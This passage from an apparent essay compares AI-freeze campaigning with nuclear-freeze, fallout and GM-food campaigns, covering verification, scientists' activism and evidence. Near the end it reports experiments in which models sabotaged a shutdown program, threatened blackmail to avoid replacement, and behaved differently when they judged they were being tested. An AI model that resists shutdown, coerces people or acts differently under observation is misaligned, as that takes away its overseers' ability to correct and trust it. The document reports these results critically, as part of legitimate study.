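The slogan is short, but it is less specific than Forsberg's demand, which named three activities and what they applied to. "AI" could mean a chatbot, a data center or a model that a company is still training. A student might reasonably think the slogan means switching off ChatGPT. "Stop training more powerful models" would be clearer, but it would leave out many of the worries that brought people to the October walkout.

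Most of the American demands are also one-sided, including Irreplaceable's. In November, four nonprofits sued five companies to freeze frontier development (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). If they won, the order would stop rivals in California together, but not their competitors in China. Humans First, a conservative-led group, has proposed export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Export controls are meant to hold other countries back, so they are close to the opposite of a mutual halt. Of the recent proposals, WeMove Europe's petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) is closer to Forsberg's, because it asks the European Union to work for an international pause.

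A domestic demand has the advantage that American voters and courts can grant it. But campaigners who choose one have to keep answering the question about China, whereas Forsberg's supporters could answer the equivalent question about the Soviet Union with their slogan.

Krauthammer's objection applies differently to AI. Reagan said that a nuclear freeze would lock in Soviet advantages. American companies have the strongest AI models today, so a mutual AI freeze would lock in an American lead. That would make it easier to defend in Washington but give China more reason to refuse. When President Trump and Xi Jinping met in November 2026, neither promised to halt any AI development. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI under human control.

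A weak demand also tends to get vague statements like these. Members of the House could vote for a freeze in 1983 and for the MX a few weeks later because the resolution required nothing of them. Irreplaceable plans to ask every politician in 2028 to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown". Almost any candidate could agree to that and then vote against every bill. The European petition has a similar gap because one of its demands is for a pause only until a global treaty "is drafted", and governments can draft a treaty without signing it.

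The safest defense is to demand an act that either happens or doesn't, by a set date. "No training run above this size after January 1" would be much harder to fake than a slowdown, though it would be a weaker slogan.

### What inspectors would count

Seismometers could pick up most nuclear tests, and satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines, but factories were harder to monitor. Reason argued that without permanent access to the whole Soviet Union, nobody would find a secret stock of missiles or a hidden production line for 20-foot cruise missiles.

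Freeze supporters had two replies. In *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, published in *Scientific American*, Forsberg argued that the freeze had to be complete because that would make it easier to verify. If a treaty allows 100 new missiles, inspectors have to find and count them all, but if it allows none, a single new missile proves a violation. *Freeze verification*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that over time a freeze would make Soviet generals less confident that they could fight a nuclear war, so inspection had only to be adequate. A few hidden missiles matter less when both sides already have thousands.

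The Federation of American Scientists (1982) suggested a compromise. Negotiators would start by assuming that everything stops, and exempt an activity only if they saw no way to stop it or if including it would hopelessly complicate the agreement.

For AI, there are three obvious things to count.

| What to count | How outsiders could count it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Sales records from a few manufacturers | Smuggled chips; better software on old chips |
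| Data centers | Satellite images, electricity use | Whether the chips are training a model or serving customers |
| Training runs | Company records, inspectors on site, logs kept by the chips | Runs hidden among other work or kept just below the limit |

Of the things an AI freeze could limit, chips are the most like warheads, because they are physical objects and very few factories can make the best ones. But unlike warheads, chips in effect improve over time, because engineers keep finding ways to train better models on the same hardware. A freeze on chips would therefore slow AI progress without stopping it. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a country with a fixed number of chips can do eight times as much with them after three years.

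The largest data centers, which use as much electricity as a city, are easy to find. But the same chips can train models and answer customers' questions, so satellite images can't show which a data center is doing.

A limit on training runs would match the demand best. European Union law already sets a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. It is fairly easy to work out what cheating at that level would take. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in real training. Ten thousand of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days:

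10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 million seconds

With cooling, they would use around 15 megawatts, which is not unusual for a data center, and newer chips would need less. So a satellite could not be relied on to catch a run at the European threshold. Frontier training today uses far more computing than that and would be much harder to hide, so an agreement that stopped only the largest runs would be easier to check. But the limit would have to fall as methods improved, and each reduction would make checking harder.

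*Freeze verification*'s argument that a little cheating doesn't matter also applies poorly to AI. One extra missile hardly changes the balance between arsenals of thousands, but if campaigners are right that a single superintelligent system could be catastrophic, one hidden training run could cause a catastrophe.

The agency in the Sanders–Casar bill could inspect American companies, but a mutual freeze needs inspectors whom both the United States and China accept, working in buildings that hold commercial and military secrets. Chips that record what they have been running might reduce how much the inspectors need to see, if both governments trusted the chips. No international body does this work now. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material in most countries but has never had the power to stop the United States, Russia or China from building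 weapons.

People said much the same in 1982. *The Freeze Debate Heats Up* observed that neither superpower had been willing to tolerate intrusive inspections. Five years later, each agreed to let the other's inspectors live beside one of its missile plants. Governments can change their minds that quickly, although in this case it took a new Soviet leader. The first American inspectors moved in at the Soviet plant in Votkinsk in July 1988, just over eight years after Forsberg published the Call in April 1980.

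## Organizing the scientists who build the technology

A private group of American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site two years before American inspectors moved in at Votkinsk. They had no treaty, only an invitation from Soviet physicists. By then scientists had spent four decades trying to restrain the weapons their profession had invented, and most of their earlier methods had achieved less.

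### Petitions inside a secret project

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a report urging the government not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating it first in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from many countries. They argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and ruin the chances of international control. Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. A few days later four senior physicists advising the government, including J. Robert Oppenheimer of the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

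Leo Szilard, one of Franck's co-authors, then wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. About 70 Chicago scientists signed it. Szilard sent it through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to it until August 1, five days before the United States bombed Hiroshima. Truman was in Germany when Groves released it and almost certainly never saw it.

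The scientists acted very late, and secrecy kept them from appealing to outsiders. They also disagreed with each other. When the laboratory's director polled 150 of them that July, the largest group, 46 percent, chose a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Such a demonstration could easily have meant bombing a Japanese target.

### Lobbying for civilian control

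The scientists were much more successful once they could speak in public. In October 1945 Congress took up a bill, backed by the War Department, that would have let serving officers run a new atomic energy commission and imposed long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations to oppose it, and these soon joined to form the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Its members worked from a small Washington office, where they explained nuclear physics to legislators, wrote for newspapers and recruited churches, unions and women's groups. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control, Truman backed it, and it became the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946.

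The FAS had a specific bill to oppose and another to support, and Congress needed FAS members because few other people could explain the subject. But both bills assumed that there would be a nuclear program, and the fight was over who would run it. The civilian commission went on building bombs, under strict secrecy. International control, which many of the scientists cared about more, failed at the United Nations. AI campaigners who settle for a new federal agency could likewise win only better supervision of an industry that keeps growing.

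### A magazine, private meetings and a petition

Other scientists worked on a longer timescale. Eugene Rabinowitch, another of Franck's co-authors, co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945, and its "Doomsday Clock" first appeared on the cover in 1947. The magazine gave arms-control experts a place to argue in public, and freeze supporters were still using it in the 1980s, though it is hard to credit it with any particular policy.

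The Pugwash conferences took the opposite approach and met in private. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons, and in July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. They spoke as individuals, so they could try out ideas that diplomats could not. In 1962 participants suggested using sealed automatic seismic stations to monitor a test ban. Negotiators took up the idea, although it did not settle their dispute over inspections. Meetings like these leave few records of who persuaded whom, so Pugwash's influence may be larger or smaller than its 1995 Nobel Peace Prize suggests.

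In January 1958, the chemist Linus Pauling and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists, a total that later reached about 11,000. In the years before the 1963 test-ban treaty, the petition made it difficult to claim that only cranks worried about fallout. But the number of signatures couldn't settle technical questions, and many of the signers were biologists or chemists rather than physicists. Edward Teller, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, could still say that the Soviets would cheat on a test ban.

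### The price they paid

Edward Condon, a physicist who advised McMahon's committee, was among the first to suffer for it. In 1948 a House committee called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Nobody showed that he was disloyal, but the investigations continued for years. The FBI also watched the FAS. In 1952 the State Department refused Pauling a passport because of his politics, so he missed a scientific meeting in London. It relented in 1954, the year he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 1960, after the petition, a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had collected signatures for him, and he refused.

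Oppenheimer had stayed an insider, but that did not protect him. In 1949 he chaired a panel that advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Four years later the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body the FAS had lobbied for, suspended his security clearance, and in June 1954 it voted four to one not to restore it. His security hearing covered his old left-wing associations as well as his advice on the bomb. The government annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after he died.

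### Checking a test ban by doing the measurement

For decades, American officials' standard objection to banning underground nuclear tests was that nobody could check compliance. Opponents of a ban claimed that the Soviets could shrink a bomb's seismic signal by a factor of 300 by exploding it in a huge cavern. If so, a 30-kiloton bomb, twice the size of Hiroshima's, would look like 100 tons of explosive. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms*, Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) call that claim exaggerated and describe how they and their colleagues responded.

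In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but Reagan declined. Two months later, at a conference in Copenhagen, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, a close adviser to Gorbachev, proposed a private laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said. Frank von Hippel, then chairman of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), offered to look for Western supporters.

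Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, was working on a similar plan. At a Moscow workshop in May 1986 he proposed stations around the main test site in each country. Velikhov spent the weekend getting his government's approval and then signed an agreement with the group's chairman.

Jonathan Berger of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography recruited the American team, which chose seismometers that could record higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used. Higher frequencies can reveal a nuclear test that an earthquake hides at lower ones. In a Norwegian recording from 1979, waves from a distant earthquake dominate the trace between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but a half-kiloton Soviet test stands out as a tall, narrow peak between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz.

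The Americans reached Kazakhstan on July 9, 1986, and began setting up three stations. They put the permanent instruments in boreholes 100 meters deep, away from surface noise. The two teams later set off chemical explosions to learn how well the local rock carried seismic waves, and in 1988 Soviet seismologists went to Nevada to do the same.

In August 1986 the House voted to halt American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviets did the same. According to von Hippel and colleagues, the House was impressed that the Soviets had let the Americans in. The dates fit that explanation. The Americans had arrived only about a month earlier, too soon for their data to have changed many minds, and the Soviet Union was not testing that year, so there were no nuclear explosions at the site for them to record. The measurements still mattered, because anyone who repeated the old objection now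 had to explain what was wrong with the stations.

The Senate took another six years, and a law ending American tests passed in October 1992. The Soviet Union no longer existed by then, so the seismologists don't deserve all the credit. The 1996 treaty that followed has never entered into force, although only North Korea has clearly broken its terms since 1998.

Cochran and Velikhov used the method again in July 1989. American negotiators had said that nobody could tell nuclear cruise missiles from ordinary ones without intrusive inspections. The Soviet navy lent the scientists a cruiser for a day, and a neutron detector on a helicopter detected the warhead from as far as 70 meters away. The three authors concluded that demonstrations and site visits get far more attention than papers do. They were describing their own work, but it is hard to think of a paper that drew as much attention.

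### The halt that biologists imposed on themselves

Biologists once went further and paused some of their own research. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They worried that a bacterium carrying a cancer virus or new drug resistance might escape from a laboratory. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US government issued guidelines based on those rules in 1976 and relaxed the guidelines a few years later, when the feared accidents had not happened.

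This moratorium held without a law, but it lasted only about seven months and covered only some experiments. The field was small, most of its money came from public grants, and Genentech, the first big company to use the technique, was founded only in 1976. The biologists also had a selfish reason to go along, since writing their own rules might keep Congress from imposing harsher ones. Critics complained that the meeting left out biological weapons and ethics, and that it let scientists judge the safety of experiments they wanted to do.

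AI researchers would find a seven-month pause much harder than the biologists did. The biologists risked losing a discovery to a rival, but an AI lab could lose customers, investors and its best staff.

### What AI lab employees have said

Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, is AI researchers' nearest equivalent to Pauling's petition. Published on July 28, it warns that the companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then become too fast for humans to control. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for pacing development. More than 1,100 people signed within a day, and the software developer Simon Willison later reported a total of 1,324.

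Szilard's signers had no power to halt anything, but some of the AI letter's signers do, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to the letter, no company or country can realistically slow down alone. But Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which made it easy for Anthropic and OpenAI to endorse. Mark Zuckerberg opposed it the same day, even though Meta's chief scientist had signed, according to Huxiu's Chinese report *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026).

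The warnings were blunter by September. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8. In posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he accused both companies of racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He told CBS News that current AI is safe to use but that he fears what comes later (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill"*).

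Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), kept his job after replying that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

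On November 24, Axios published the broadest account so far. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. The sources said researchers had found these models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want to stop training new models.

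Only the second group agrees with the freeze campaign. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to sell may still accept the company using it internally, and staff were debating that option. A freeze would stop the next training run whether or not anyone planned to sell the resulting model. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded part of this point, telling Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

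### Are the warnings advertising?

Sceptics suspect AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful, whereas nobody accused Szilard of having a commercial motive for his warnings. This suspicion was harder to dispel in 2026 because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Some critics of the July letter also suspected the leading companies of wanting regulation that would protect them from competitors.

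Coxon replied that the fears are "not a marketing stunt", and he had some evidence. He quit Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of the stock it had promised him (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He had little reason to give up that stock just to advertise a company he was leaving. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of recklessness seems unlikely to raise their price. He also admitted that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, which someone inventing a scandal would probably have left out.

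A reasonable test of sincerity is how much a person gives up by giving the warning. By that test, Coxon's resignation is strong evidence, and a company's endorsement of a letter that doesn't yet require it to do anything is weak evidence. A sincere person can still be wrong, and a company's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false. The digital rights group Fight for the Future took roughly the latter view in its September statement, which was headed *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (Common Dreams, 2026).

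### Shares, jobs and disagreements

Unlike the physicists of the Manhattan Project, AI researchers can hold shares in the organization they work for. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a researcher who left OpenAI after eight months with about $700,000 of its stock. A freeze that halved the company's value would cost someone in that position $350,000. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just fired, and the board gave in within days. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that his removal had put at risk. Lab employees therefore have leverage, but in their most successful revolt they used it to keep the company going. However, a researcher who has already sold some shares can afford to quit.

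Most AI researchers who warn about the technology still help build it. By the time the FAS was lobbying Congress, many of its members were returning to universities, where they did not have to work on bombs. An AI researcher who resigns loses access to the newest models, and one who stays has to be careful about what they say. In an earlier open letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Still, AI critics risk only money and their careers, and none has yet had a passport taken away.

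AI researchers disagree with each other, as the nuclear scientists did. But Teller and his opponents were arguing partly about how small an explosion a seismometer could detect, which could be tested. No instrument can measure whether a system that doesn't exist yet will escape control. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and a colleague who thinks the chance is close to zero can't prove him wrong.

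Whether outsiders could check an AI freeze is a more practical question, and lab employees know more about it than anyone. Their July letter asks the government to support work on tools for checking one. Velikhov and Cochran didn't wait for their governments to ask before working on verification. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, made a similar point in a comment under the letter, saying he would like the labs to start designing such tools voluntarily.

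The closest match to the Kazakhstan stations would be a joint trial at one American and one Chinese data center, to test whether visiting engineers can tell a training run from ordinary customer traffic without seeing confidential information. The trial would not require a treaty, only companies willing to admit the engineers and someone in Beijing with the standing Velikhov had in Moscow. Von Hippel and colleagues note that the present governments in Beijing, Moscow and Washington have not welcomed ideas from independent scientists.

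## Producing evidence of a harm people cannot see

Campaigners against fallout had a much harder subject to explain than the seismologists in Kazakhstan, and they had to reach ordinary parents rather than officials who already followed arms control. Radioactive dust from a distant test has no taste or smell, and any cancer it causes appears years later and looks like other cancers. Campaigners in St. Louis collected children's teeth as evidence of the fallout.

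### Strontium in baby teeth

Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, a radioactive substance that was new to the environment in the 1940s. Hydrogen bombs threw it into the stratosphere, and rain later brought it down around the world. Because strontium is chemically similar to calcium, it passed from soil to grass, into cows' milk, and then into children's bones. *Collecting data on a global scale* (de Chadarevian, 2024) explains that researchers worried about it more than about other fallout because it stays in the body. Strontium-90 takes nearly 29 years to lose half its radioactivity, compared with eight days for iodine-131.

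Bone would have been the obvious thing to test, but it came from autopsies. The US Atomic Energy Commission had been secretly collecting bone since 1953. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) puts the total at more than 1,500 human samples, many taken from dead children without their parents' consent.

Baby teeth were easier to get than bone, and they kept a more lasting record because a tooth's crown hardly changes once it has formed, while the body keeps renewing bone. Rosenthal estimated in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children* that about a third of a baby incisor's crown forms before birth. A tooth that falls out at seven therefore records what the mother and baby ate and drank around the time of the birth.

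In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar suggested in *Nature* that health agencies everywhere collect baby teeth. The worldwide project never happened, but that December the Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information took up the idea. The biologist Barry Commoner, other scientists and local volunteers had founded the committee that spring. They had to hurry because the teeth children were losing in 1958 had formed in about 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb, and without them there would be no baseline for later teeth. St. Louis also had its own reason to worry, because a federal survey of milk in five cities had found the most strontium-90 there.

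Volunteers left forms in schools, libraries and drugstores, and every child who sent in a tooth got a button that read "I gave my tooth to science". Letters addressed only to "Tooth Fairy, St. Louis" reached the office, according to The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014). The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet for the public, reported 10,000 teeth in one month of 1960. By 1970 the volunteers had collected more than 300,000 teeth.

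The form was as important to the science as the button was to recruitment. It asked for the child's date of birth, where the mother had lived while pregnant, where the child had spent its first year, and what milk it had drunk. Single teeth were hard to test accurately, so the researchers sorted them by type, birth date and how the child was fed, and the laboratory ground them up in batches. The US Public Health Service paid for the laboratory work, so one federal agency was funding a check on another's reassurances.

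Louise Reiss, the physician who ran the survey, published *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* in *Science* in November 1961, with results from 20,439 teeth. She showed that teeth and bones take up strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio, so teeth could stand in for autopsies. She also found that the level was rising. Incisors from bottle-fed children born in late 1951 contained 0.188 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium, and those from children born in late 1954 contained 0.588, about three times as much. (One picocurie is about two atoms decaying per minute.)

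When the Senate voted on the test-ban treaty in September 1963, the published tooth results showed a three- to sevenfold rise. The fiftyfold rise often given in popular accounts is also correct, but it includes later measurements. Rosenthal measured a peak of 10.6 picocuries in children born around the end of 1963, who didn't lose their incisors until about 1970.

### What the teeth did for the test ban

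The survey's scientists sent their results to Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, who discussed them with Kennedy. In August 1963 Eric Reiss, Louise's husband and also a physician, told the Senate that the buildup of fallout in people was a reason to approve the treaty. The Appendix overstates the survey's influence by crediting it with persuading Kennedy to sign. Negotiators had agreed on the text in July, before the Senate hearings, and the story that Kennedy telephoned Louise Reiss at home rests on her son's recollection.

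It is easier to believe that the tooth survey influenced the Senate. Commoner recalled that senators received piles of letters from parents who could explain exactly why strontium-90 was dangerous. He was praising his own project, and a United Nations scientific committee had also called for an end to testing in 1962. Still, de Chadarevian thinks the survey did more than the UN report to change American opinion. That seems plausible, because the survey gave Missouri parents evidence about local children, while the UN committee published world maps of fallout.

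The committee's decision, after some argument, to inform people rather than campaign probably also helped. Commoner openly opposed testing, but the committee's publications explained what scientists knew and didn't know. Washington University stood by the survey when critics called it pro-communist.

### Did the strontium make anyone ill?

The original survey did not address this question. In 2001 staff at Washington University found close to 100,000 untested teeth in storage and gave them to the Radiation and Public Health Project, a group critical of nuclear power. Ten years later the group's researchers compared 20 men who had died of cancer by age 50 with 40 healthy men of the same age. The baby teeth of the men who died contained more than twice as much strontium-90.

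Twenty deaths are very few, and by 2021 nobody had tried to repeat the study. Joseph Mangano, who runs the group and co-wrote the study, called the work "not yet conclusive" (Mangano (2011), in *Incisors in the heartland*). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already dismissed the group's earlier research on teeth near reactors, citing tiny samples and missing control groups (NRC (2004), *Radiation Protection and the "Tooth Fairy" Issue*). The commission licenses those reactors, so it isn't a neutral judge, but its objection about sample size also applies to the 2011 study.

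A Harvard team has been tracing the people who donated teeth as children. *Cancer Incidence and Childhood Residence Near the Coldwater Creek Radioactive Waste Site* (Leung, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports more cancer among donors who grew up near a St. Louis creek contaminated by uranium waste. That result concerns the creek, not fallout, and the team had no radioactivity measurements from the donors' teeth.

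The exposure is beyond doubt, but its effect on those children is still unknown. *Strontium-90 in Deciduous Teeth Collected in Northern Finland* (Rytomaa, 1972) found that strontium-90 levels in baby teeth there also climbed through the 1950s and jumped in 1962 and 1963. According to the NRC, the average dose from swallowing strontium-90 was about what a passenger receives on a flight over the pole. A risk that small can still kill many people when everyone is exposed to it. One federal estimate attributed 15,000 fatal cancers among Americans to all fallout, not counting the effects of strontium-90 inside the body.

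### Taco shells

In September 2000 a coalition called Genetically Engineered Food Alert had taco shells from a supermarket tested in a laboratory. The laboratory found DNA from StarLink, a GM corn that regulators had approved for animals but not for people, because its insect-killing protein, Cry9C, resembled known food allergens in some ways. Kraft, which sold the shells, recalled them within days. Other companies followed, and the recalls eventually covered more than 300 products.

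People then began to report allergic reactions. A University of Hawaii bulletin counts 51 complaints to the government, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) investigated them. The CDC's *Executive Summary* describes 28 of the cases as apparent allergic reactions in people who might have eaten the corn. Seventeen of those people gave blood, and none of the samples contained the antibodies that would indicate an allergy to Cry9C. A second laboratory got very similar results.

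CDC's *Summary and Recommendations* reports no evidence that Cry9C caused the reactions but does not completely rule it out. The laboratory had no blood from anyone known to be allergic to the protein, so it could not confirm that the test would detect a real allergy. Rebecca Goldburg of Environmental Defense, quoted in GMWatch's *StarLink report unscientific, doesn't absolve, fails to soothe*, said the investigators had tested a few volunteers rather than the people most at risk, such as young children. Both points are fair reasons for doubt, but neither is evidence that anyone was harmed. BioCentury's *Low probability that StarLink causes allergic reactions* reported that a scientific panel advising the government thought Cry9C had a moderate chance of being an allergen but a low chance of causing reactions at the levels in food.

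The CDC's result did little to weaken the campaigners' original claim. They had said only that unapproved corn had got into food, which was true whether or not anyone fell ill.

### Potatoes and rats

Two other campaigns against GM food relied on evidence that was later discredited. In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television that rats fed GM potatoes had grown poorly and had weakened immune systems. He had not yet published the work. The institute suspended him within days, which led many campaigners to see him as a martyr.

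The potatoes carried a gene for a snowdrop protein that protects plants against insects. Pusztai also fed some rats ordinary potatoes with the protein mixed in. Those rats seemed to do better, so he blamed the process of genetic modification rather than the protein. But the GM potatoes also differed from the ordinary ones in their nutrients, which could have produced the same result. The Royal Society reviewed the data in 1999 and found the experiments too flawed to support any conclusion. *The Lancet* published part of the work that October, describing changes in the gut based on groups of only six rats.

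In September 2012, the French biologist Gilles-Eric Séralini published a two-year study of 200 rats fed various combinations of a GM corn and the weedkiller Roundup. He reported more tumors and earlier deaths, and published photographs of rats with enormous tumors. Reporters who wanted to see the paper in advance had to promise not to show it to other scientists.

Each group contained ten rats of one sex, and the strain Séralini used often develops tumors in old age anyway. Three of the ten males in the control group died early, compared with five of ten in the worst groups on GM corn. If the diet made no difference, at least five of those eight deaths would still fall in the GM group about a third of the time. The gap was wider among females, but Séralini compared many groups with a single control group and quoted the worst of them. The journal retracted the paper in 2013 as inconclusive,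 though it found no fraud, and another journal republished it the next year. A later two-year study funded by the European Union used 50 rats of each sex per group and found no harm from the same corn.

| Case | Measurement | Sample | Repetition | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby teeth | Strontium-90 per gram of calcium | 20,439 teeth, sorted by age and diet | Same pattern in Finland | Children are absorbing fallout |
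| StarLink | DNA of one unapproved corn | A few taco shells | Further tests led to more recalls | This corn is in food |
| Pusztai | Growth, immunity, gut changes | About six rats per group | None before he went on television | Genetic modification itself may do harm |
| Séralini | Tumors and deaths | Ten rats per group | Larger study found no harm | This corn and Roundup cause disease |

The sample size a campaign needs depends on what it wants to claim. A few taco shells were enough to prove that StarLink corn was in the food supply, because that claim needs only one clear example. To show that a food makes animals ill, a campaign has to compare animals that ate it with similar animals that didn't, and use enough in each group to rule out chance.

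Weak evidence can still change policy. Kenya banned imports of GM food in November 2012, citing Séralini's study, and kept the ban for ten years. But unlike the survey's volunteers, campaigners who rely on such a study have to keep defending it, and it gives opponents an easy way to dismiss the campaigners' better arguments.

### Demonstrations with AI models

AI campaigners also have to explain a danger that most people have never seen. In the best-known demonstrations of 2025, researchers put a model in an artificial situation and recorded what it did.

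In May 2025, Palisade Research, a California nonprofit that makes such demonstrations for the public and policymakers, gave models a series of simple math problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model requested the next problem. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the program in 7 of 100. About a week later, the *Wall Street Journal* published an opinion article about the result, headlined "AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control".

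The headline went well beyond what the experiment had shown. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test and found that the sabotage stopped when the instructions made clear that the shutdown mattered more than the math. This suggests that o3 was trying to finish its task, not to preserve itself. Palisade then tested newer models and found that some still interfered after explicit orders not to, at rates that depended heavily on the wording. A model that ignores a clear order is a concern whatever the reason, but the 7 percent figure applies to one set of instructions, not to o3 in general.

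Anthropic's blackmail experiment of June 2025 reached even more people, including viewers of the CBS program *60 Minutes*. Its researchers invented a company in which an AI model handled the email. The model learned from the messages that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96 percent of runs, and models from other companies did much the same. Anthropic said it had deliberately left the models few other options and had seen no such behavior in real use.

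That July, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute compared this kind of work to the ape-language experiments of the 1970s, which had also relied on striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. The Royal Society made a similar criticism of Pusztai. The criticism weakens claims about how often a model would blackmail someone more than it weakens the modest claim that a model *can*, because a single run is enough to show that.

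A demonstration from January 2026 was much more like the tooth survey, because it used a large random sample to measure something countable that had already happened. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had posted on X over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of them were sexualized and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The group hadn't looked at users' requests, so it couldn't tell how many of the pictures were altered photographs of real people. The estimate also didn't prompt X to restrict the image feature, since X had done so a week earlier under pressure from regulators.

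Nobody has evidence of that quality for the catastrophe that many freeze campaigners fear. The teeth already contained strontium, so scientists only had to argue about how much harm a given dose does. After a laboratory test of an AI model, they also have to argue about whether the behavior would ever occur outside the laboratory. Unlike the amount of strontium in a tooth, a model's behavior can change because it is being tested. In another version of the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 made the threat in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was probably a test.

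Campaigners could narrow the gap by collecting records of what AI systems do in ordinary use. Parents owned the teeth and could give them away, but AI companies hold most of the records of their models' behavior. Users can still donate their own conversations. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI gathered about a million by offering users free access to ChatGPT. A similar collection, labeled with dates and model versions, could show whether newer models deceive or disobey more often. It would have to begin soon to capture a baseline, as the St. Louis survey did. It would also miss the unreleased models that worried lab employees in November, because only the companies can use those.

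## Campaigning before a disaster and after one

The St. Louis tooth survey took three years to publish its first results, while the accident at Three Mile Island turned many Americans against nuclear power within days. A *trigger event* is an accident, scandal or injustice that suddenly raises public concern and lets a movement grow. Some protest researchers think AI campaigns are small because AI has not had a trigger event.

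### Why some accidents lead to laws

Political scientists use a narrower term, *focusing event*, which Thomas Birkland did much to develop. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares American politics after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or group, or shows that worse harm to them is possible, and the public hears about it at about the same time as officials do. The timing matters because officials and companies usually learn of a problem first and can play it down. They can't do that when the evening news shows a tanker that has run aground, and people suddenly listen to groups that have complained for years.

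A hearing doesn't always lead to a law. Congress had argued about oil-spill legislation for 14 years when the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. The Three Mile Island reactor accident had less concrete results. Birkland argues that this was because everyone could see the oil, while the damage from the reactor was intangible and Americans were already divided over nuclear power. It probably also helped that legislators had spent those years working out what an oil-spill law might say.

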